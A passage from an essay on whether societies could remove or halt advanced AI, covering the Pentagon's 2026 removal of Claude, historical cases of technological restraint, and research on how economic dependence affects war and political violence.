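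Civilian agencies had an easier time giving up Claude. They used it for tasks such as writing reports and summarising documents, and tested it as a coding assistant, according to FedScoop. The departments of State, Treasury, and Health and Human Services began moving to rivals such as OpenAI on the Monday after the order, The Jerusalem Post reported.

The Pentagon's deadline for removing Claude slipped twice. Six months from the announcement would have been 27 August. A memo of 6 March gave 180 days, until 2 September, and a nearly identical memo of 2 April restarted the 180 days, moving the deadline to 29 September (Breaking Defense, *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1*, 2026). Officials were to remove Claude from nuclear weapons and missile defence systems first (Alper, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*, 2026). They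 could ask to keep it longer only for critical work with no workable alternative.

Many users did not want to give up Claude. In March, Air Force Times (2026) reported that some were delaying the change and others were preparing to switch back once the dispute was over. Capacity reported warnings that replacement could take 18 months. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that engineers can swap one model for another on a classified network in minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. Contractors may also not know that a program they use depends on Claude, because software companies buy parts of their products from one another.

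The work still went much faster than the pessimists expected. On 10 September, six and a half months after the order, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said about 90% of it was finished (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Maven, a Palantir system that helps commanders choose targets, had switched months earlier. Michael had argued for the ban, so he had a reason to make the change sound easy. He said Maven's users preferred the newer OpenAI models and found xAI's much faster. Users in March had thought Claude was better than the alternatives, but both could be true, since the models had changed in between. Removal was still under way on 25 September, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

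The ban also had gaps. In June, news broke that the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Defense Department, was using Anthropic's Mythos model for offensive cyber operations, and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working there (Novak, 2026, *It Sure Seems Like Pete Hegseth Is Losing His War Against Anthropic*). Later that month, parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). The government seems to have kept the model longest where it was hardest to replace.

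One court then struck down part of the ban, and another upheld a different part. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that on 27 August Judge Rita Lin struck down the order to all agencies but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. On 25 September, an appeals court ruled 2–1 that the Pentagon could exclude Claude under a different law. Bot Mutiny reports that the Pentagon acted partly because it feared Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic said it had no remote kill switch. The judges replied that the company shaped Claude's behaviour in each new version, and that the Pentagon could not use AI "trapped in amber", without updates.

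This is the best evidence so far that an organisation can remove an AI model from the middle of its work, even during a war. But it hardly shows that the Pentagon could give up AI. The Pentagon moved the work to other companies' models, and Michael mainly regretted that it had relied on only one.

### Comparing the cases

The last row describes a worldwide removal of advanced AI, which nobody has attempted.

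| Case | Substitute available? | Few producers? | Visible harm? | Can others check? | Do rivals gain by refusing? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guns in Japan | Older weapons, and little need for any | Yes | Yes, in the civil wars | Partly, through registration | Not until foreign warships came |
| Leaded petrol | Yes, slightly dearer | Yes | Yes, after decades | Yes, by testing fuel | Hardly |
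| CFCs | Yes, within a few years | Yes | Yes, the ozone hole | Yes, by testing air | No, because of trade limits |
| German nuclear power | Yes, at a high cost | Yes | At Fukushima, not in Germany | Yes | Somewhat, through cheaper power |
| Amish devices | Yes, including neighbours' help | No | Yes, by the Amish's own standards | Yes, in a small community | Yes, in business |
| Huawei equipment | Yes | Yes | No proven sabotage | Mostly | Slightly, through cheaper equipment |
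| Claude at the Pentagon | Yes, rival models | Yes, one | None | Partly, since contractors may miss some uses | Little, because rival models are similar |
| All advanced AI | Only people and ordinary software | For the largest models and chips, but not for open-weight copies | Disputed | Partly, for large sites | Yes, perhaps enormously |

Visible harm makes a society more likely to give up a technology, but having a substitute seems to matter more. The Huawei and Claude rows show that a government will act on a fear alone if it can buy something similar elsewhere. Every successful withdrawal in the table either had a substitute or, as in Japan, followed a fall in demand. De Garis's claim is therefore too strong for a single product, but it may still be right about a whole kind of technology.

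Advanced AI differs from the other cases mainly because it has no close substitute and a rival might gain more by keeping it. Germany could give up nuclear power while France kept its reactors because France could not use them to dominate Germany. An American president asked to give up AI while China kept it would worry that China could use it to dominate the United States.

These are also only seven cases, chosen partly because people remember them. They cannot give the odds that a withdrawal will succeed.

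### Removing what is in use, and not building what comes next

In 1997 scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Dozens of countries have since banned the cloning of human babies, and nobody has credibly claimed to have cloned one. Difficulty is only part of the reason. In 2018 researchers in China announced that they had cloned two monkeys, although they had to place 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers.

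Societies gave up very little by banning human cloning. No clinic depended on it and nobody lost a job, so there has been no large industry to resist the ban. Most people who wanted children had other ways to have them, and cloning would have carried a high risk of miscarriage or a sick child.

A society's refusal to use a technology can still fail. Later in 2018, He Jiankui, another scientist in China, announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, despite a wide consensus that nobody should try this yet. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. His work needed only a small team, which made it easier to hide than a huge AI training run.

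Proposals to halt superintelligence mostly ask for this kind of refusal. The Future of Life Institute's statement does not ask people to give up existing chatbots. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* explicitly aims to keep today's safe AI applications available. The draft treaty would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips, prohibit some research and permit attacks on violators.

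De Garis's reply to the kill switch, that people would starve without the machines, therefore doesn't answer these proposals. People depend on the systems they already have, not on a superintelligence that does not exist. If the Terrans acted before one was built, they would not have to take away anything people relied on.

The line is less clear in practice. AI companies have borrowed and built in the expectation of better models, so a halt would cost investors and workers a great deal even if every current product stayed online. An old model also loses value as the world changes. A bank that uses AI to find security flaws may not be safe with a 2026 model in 2032 if criminals have something newer. This is the appeals court's point about amber, and it means a long halt could come to feel like a slow withdrawal.

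Waiting also makes a new model harder to refuse, because once people work with it, refusing it means taking it away from them. Companies can reduce this problem by telling customers in advance which abilities they will not add, but their competitors would have to do the same.

### How common is restraint?

Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, argues in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022) that people give up on restraint too quickly. She notes that societies often hold back technologies that seem very valuable, including human genetic engineering and some kinds of medical research. She also questions whether AI is an arms race that a country has to win, since a country would gain nothing by building the machine first if it would kill everyone.

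Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, makes a similar case from history in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). He finds many promising technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, even though others at the time considered them inevitable. He says his list has about 160 candidate cases, many of which need much more analysis.

A long list of examples of restraint is enough to refute the claim that people always build whatever they can. We can learn little from it about how often restraint works, because nobody has made a matching list of failed attempts. Some of the examples may also not be restraint. Early electric cars, for example, lost to petrol cars largely because their batteries were poor, and engineers returned to them when batteries improved.

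The stronger reply to Grace and Maas is that AI has more military and economic value than most of the technologies on such lists. Human cloning, for example, does not help a country win wars or raise its output. A fair comparison is with what powerful states have done about weapons.

South Africa built six nuclear bombs and had dismantled all of them by the early 1990s. The government did this when the Cold War was ending and it no longer expected to need them. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and a treaty banning them followed in 1972. The United States gave up little, since it still had nuclear weapons. The treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly enlarged its programme. Western governments learned how large the programme was mainly from scientists who defected around the end of the Cold War.

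The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, also signed in 1972, is a better precedent for AI. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to build nationwide defences against each other's missiles, because each feared that such defences would speed up the arms race and make a first strike more tempting. The defences had obvious military value, and both countries knew how to start building them. Each could count the other's radars and launchers by satellite. The Soviet Union built one large radar where the treaty did not allow it, but American analysts found it and the Soviets eventually agreed to take it down.

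The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty suggests that two rivals can leave a valuable weapon unbuilt if both see it as a danger and each can monitor the other. A similar agreement on AI would be harder, because satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show what its computers are doing. The treaty also lasted only as long as both countries wanted it, and the United States withdrew in 2002 to build missile defences.

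## Does dependence on AI make violence more likely or less?

A society that depends heavily on AI would lose a great deal by giving it up, and also by fighting a war over it. Most people might therefore leave AI alone, and governments might hesitate to bomb the data centres and chip factories that their own economies rely on. But dependence also makes AI harder to remove peacefully, and people who expect it to kill them may resort to violence instead.

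Nobody has measured how dependence on AI affects violence. The closest evidence comes from research on trade and war, because countries that trade heavily also come to depend on each other.

### Trade and peace

The best-known argument that dependence makes fighting pointless comes from Norman Angell's *The Great Illusion* (1910). Angell argued that wealth in an industrial economy rests largely on credit and contracts, so a conqueror who tried to seize it would destroy much of it and damage his own country's banks.

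World Peace Foundation's *The Great Illusion 114 Years On* points out that Angell had called war irrational, not impossible. The First World War, which began four years later, therefore didn't refute him, though people often say it did. But his argument is less reassuring when read this way, because governments can act irrationally again.

In *Causes of Peace*, the political scientists Oneal and Russett (2001) studied disputes in which one state threatened or used military force against another, covering nearly 10,000 pairs of countries between 1885 and 1992. In earlier work they had found that, in any year, such a dispute was 43% less likely between two countries that both depended economically on their trade with each other than between a typical pair. It was 71% less likely if both countries were also more democratic and shared membership of many international organisations.

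Trade and peace could go together only because merchants avoid countries that may soon fight. Oneal and Russett therefore tested whether past trade between two countries helped predict disputes between them after accounting for their earlier disputes, and it did. For two neighbouring countries, going from little trade to a lot lowered the yearly chance of a deadly dispute from 0.86% to 0.58%.

But Nathaniel Beck and colleagues found that the link disappeared when they accounted for how long two countries had been at peace. Russett and Oneal (1999) defended it against this and other criticisms in *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications*. In *Disputes, democracies, and dependencies*, Ward, Siverson and Cao tested the models on cases outside the data used to build them and found the well-known results "plagued by overfitting", meaning that the models partly describe accidents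 in the old data.

The best evidence on whether trade prevents conflict now comes from air freight. From the 1960s, better aircraft made trade much cheaper between countries that are far apart by sea but close by air. Lithuania and Iraq, for example, are 14,000 kilometres apart by sea but less than 3,000 by air. Germany and Norway gained little because the sea route between them was already short. *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used these differences, which have nothing to do with how well two governments get on, to estimate the effect of trade on conflict from 1962 to 2014. Doubling the trade between two countries reduced their chance of military conflict by roughly 30%, according to CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, which one of the researchers co-wrote.

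This is fairly strong evidence that economic ties reduce fighting on average. But a 30% reduction still leaves most of the risk, and few of the pairs of countries in the data were nuclear powers competing over a technology that each thought might decide its future.

### When a country expects to lose its supplies

Trade can restrain a government only if it expects the trade to continue. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that leaders who expect a partner to cut off trade may decide to fight while they still can.

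A discussion of the book by McAllister, Fordham and colleagues (2016) includes a simple example. A country has an economy of 100, and trade raises it to 110. If its partner then stops trading, the economy falls to 85, because it has reorganised around things it can no longer buy. The country's dependence is therefore 25, although it gained only 10 from trade. AI could also make a country's dependence much larger than its gain. A country that had let its clerks and programmers lose their skills would be worse off without AI than it was before it had any.

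Copeland's main case is Japan in 1941. After the United States cut off Japan's oil, Japanese leaders tried three rounds of diplomacy. They moved decisively towards war only in late November, when it was clear that President Roosevelt would not give way. They thought their economy might eventually recover, but feared that the United States and the Soviet Union would overtake them militarily in the meantime.

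Benjamin Fordham, another political scientist, objects that Copeland studied only crises, wars and the years leading up to them. This leaves out countries that traded and stayed at peace, such as Britain and the United States after 1896, so the book probably understates how often trade prevents war. Fordham also notes that political assassinations had helped put uncompromising men in charge of Japan. Other leaders might have responded differently to the same embargo.

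Copeland's theory predicts that falling trade is the most dangerous. Oneal and Russett tested this by comparing three pairs of countries that ended up with the same high level of trade. The yearly chance of a dispute with deaths was 0.58% if trade had been steady for seven years, 0.61% if it had been rising and 0.55% if it had been falling. This is weak evidence against the theory, because the differences are tiny and a seven-year trend would barely reflect an embargo that began a few months before an attack.

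### Taiwan's chip factories

China claims Taiwan, where TSMC has its main chip factories. Many people call these factories a "silicon shield". They think the factories protect the island because China and the United States would both lose too much if a war stopped production.

Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, agree that chips discourage an invasion but give a different reason. TSMC needs Dutch machines, American design software and Japanese chemicals, so an invader would probably end up with factories it could not use. If TSMC could make chips using only Taiwanese supplies, China would have a motive to capture the factories and run them itself. Conquerors can go on using oil and farmland they seize. Pham and Scholten therefore think that how much two countries trade matters less than whether they trade things that neither can replace or seize. The research behind their argument,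 *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026), concludes that complex supply chains generally discourage war and that moving production back home could make war more likely.

This is a good reason for China not to invade Taiwan for its chips, but a weaker reason not to destroy the factories, which an attacker might do to hold back American AI. Losing the factories would badly hurt the United States. Nvidia's newest computing platform alone relies on 150 Taiwanese suppliers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*. China is preparing to manage without Taiwan's factories. Its regulators are considering a rule that would stop companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from having their advanced chips made abroad.

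If China learns to do without Taiwan's chips while the United States still relies on them, the factories will restrain only the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations takes China's plans as evidence that President Xi does not want Taiwan for its chips, since he is pushing Chinese companies to do without them. He wants the island for reasons much older than AI, so chips alone may not stop him.

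### Dependence as a weapon

Countries rarely depend on each other equally. In finance and communications, a few hubs handle much of the traffic, and a government with legal power over a hub can use it to spy on other countries or cut them off. Farrell and Newman (2019) call this "weaponized interdependence". They found that the United States and its allies could both spy on countries and cut them off through the messaging network that banks use to arrange transfers. On the internet, the United States could make companies hand over information but lacked the domestic institutions to order them to cut off other countries.

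AI chips are more like banking in this respect, because the United States already has a system of export controls and has used it against China since 2022. AI services offer similar opportunities, since a company that runs a model for foreign customers can see what they ask it and can stop serving them. The makers of open-weight models lack this power because customers can run the models themselves.

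A government that can restrict a rival's chip supply may have less reason to bomb its data centres. Shared systems can also discourage attacks. Farrell and Newman cite the political scientist Joseph Nye, who argues that states are less likely to launch cyberattacks that would also damage their own economies. But the rival may respond to restrictions by going to war, as Japan did in 1941 after the United States cut off its oil. It may also try to become independent, as China is doing, which would leave it with less to lose from a war.

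Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2025), in *The Fragmentation Paradox*, model this last danger. Two leaders are trying to settle a dispute, and each knows what a war would cost his own country but not what it would cost the other's. Whoever admits to the higher cost has to make a concession, so both understate their own. If they understate it too much, the talks fail and they fight. Heavy trade makes war so expensive for both that the talks are unlikely to fail. A country that reduces its trade with a rival can make smaller concessions, but it runs a greater risk of war.

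Mayer and colleagues apply the model to American tariffs on Chinese goods. If they ignore the risk of war, the best tariff for the United States is 13%. If they include it and assume that the two countries are very likely to settle a dispute peacefully, the best tariff is 8%. The best tariff rises as a peaceful settlement becomes less likely, but it returns to 13% only when the chance of one falls below 60%. These figures depend on how well each leader can judge the other, which nobody can observe directly. The model also assumes that disputes begin for reasons unrelated to trade, whereas in Copeland's account a trade cut-off may itself cause the war.

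### Who would still want to remove AI?

Inside a country, dependence works differently, because it changes how much people would have to give up to be rid of AI.

Suppose a catastrophe would take everything people have, and they support removing AI if they expect to lose more by keeping it than by removing it. If removal means losing 1% of what they have, everyone who puts the chance of catastrophe above 1% supports it. If it means losing 30%, only those who put the chance above 30% do.

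In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 500 put the chance of catastrophe at 0.5%, 250 at 5%, 150 at 20%, 80 at 50% and 20 at 90%.

| Cost of removal, as a share of everything people have | Supporters of removal | Their average estimate of the danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 500 | 20% |
| 10% | 250 | 35% |
| 30% | 100 | 58% |
| 60% | 20 | 90% |

As the cost rises from 1% to 30%, the opposition loses four-fifths of its members, and those who remain are nearly three times as worried on average. The average rises because the moderates leave, even though nobody has changed their mind about the danger. A journalist who interviewed opponents of AI ten years apart might mistakenly think that individual opponents had become more extreme.

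A smaller opposition is less able to win a vote or raise an army. But its remaining members have the most reason to feel desperate, and fewer moderate allies who might talk them out of violence.

The rising cost of removing AI also gives people a reason to act early. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe and expects to find out for certain in a few years, while there is still time to act. If removal will always cost 1%, he should wait, because he will have to remove AI only if the danger is real. Waiting then costs 0.2% on average, compared with 1% for acting now. If the cost will have risen to 30% by the time he finds out, waiting costs 6% on average, and he should act now. At those costs, anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe above about 3.3% should also act now.

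A government could try to reassure people who see this as their last chance to stop AI by promising to remove it later if it proved dangerous. They would have good reason to doubt the promise, because it would become harder to keep every year. This is a commitment problem, like the one that can push a declining state into war. Urgency is an equally good reason for a petition or an early ban, but people who expect no later chance will find it harder to accept losing a vote.

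### What the calculation leaves out

Removing AI might fail. If removal has a 50% chance of working and costs 30% whether or not it works, people will support it only if they think the probability of danger is above 60%. If its chance of working is below 30%, nobody should support it, even if they are certain of the danger.

People also count different things as losses. Someone who values the future of humanity ten times as much as everything he has himself would support removing AI, even if it meant losing 30% of what he has, as long as he put the danger above 3%. De Garis's Terrans think this way, so growing dependence might do little to reduce their number.

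Removing AI would affect people differently. A translator who has lost her job to AI might gain from its removal even if she sees no danger of extinction. *Small states are the best bet for keeping world at peace* (Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, 2026) describes a similar pattern in US trade with China. The country as a whole gained enormously, but some workers and industries lost heavily, and the resulting anger fed populism and nationalism. A society can therefore depend on AI while many of its members don't benefit, and people who make their living with some machines can still destroy other machines, as the Luddites did.

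Finally, people can want AI removed without being willing to attack anyone. Burning one data centre would hardly change the chance of catastrophe, so a person who applied the same calculation to arson would not commit it. But some attackers don't calculate at all, because they are angry or ill.

### More damage from each attack

Dependence increases the harm that a few people can do. In 2024 a single faulty update from CrowdStrike disrupted airlines and hospitals. If hospitals and payment systems came to rely on a few AI services, a small group could cause disruption across a whole country by damaging one of them. This would make the services more attractive targets for extremists and for foreign governments that hire saboteurs.

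Dependence on AI would also make attackers less popular. People who miss an operation or can't pay for food are likely to blame whoever caused the outage, and a government will spend more on guarding services it can't do without. An organised rebellion needs public sympathy and places to hide, and both would become harder to find. Dependence therefore probably makes a mass uprising against AI less likely, but it makes sabotage by small groups more damaging and perhaps more tempting.

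### Observations that would help to decide

Researchers could test part of this by surveying the same people for years, as the University of California, Davis, does for political violence. If dependence calms people, those who come to rely on AI should become less willing to support violence against it. If it mainly causes moderates to leave the opposition, the remaining opponents should be fewer and more extreme as a group, although each of them changes little. It would be more worrying if the same individuals became more supportive of violence as they lost hope of a lawful ban.

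Another test would be to compare what happens after legislators reject bans on AI. If threats and attacks rose more when a ban was rejected because the economy could no longer do without AI than when one was rejected for other reasons, this would suggest that losing the peaceful means of removing AI leads to violence. Researchers would first need a reliable count of such attacks, which does not yet exist.

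Between states, timing would be the most useful clue to which theory is right. Copeland's theory implies that China should become more aggressive soon after new export controls, or when its leaders expect some. If Pham and Scholten are right, the danger should grow mainly as China learns to make advanced chips without foreign machines. Both could happen at the same time, because export controls give China a strong reason to develop its own machines.
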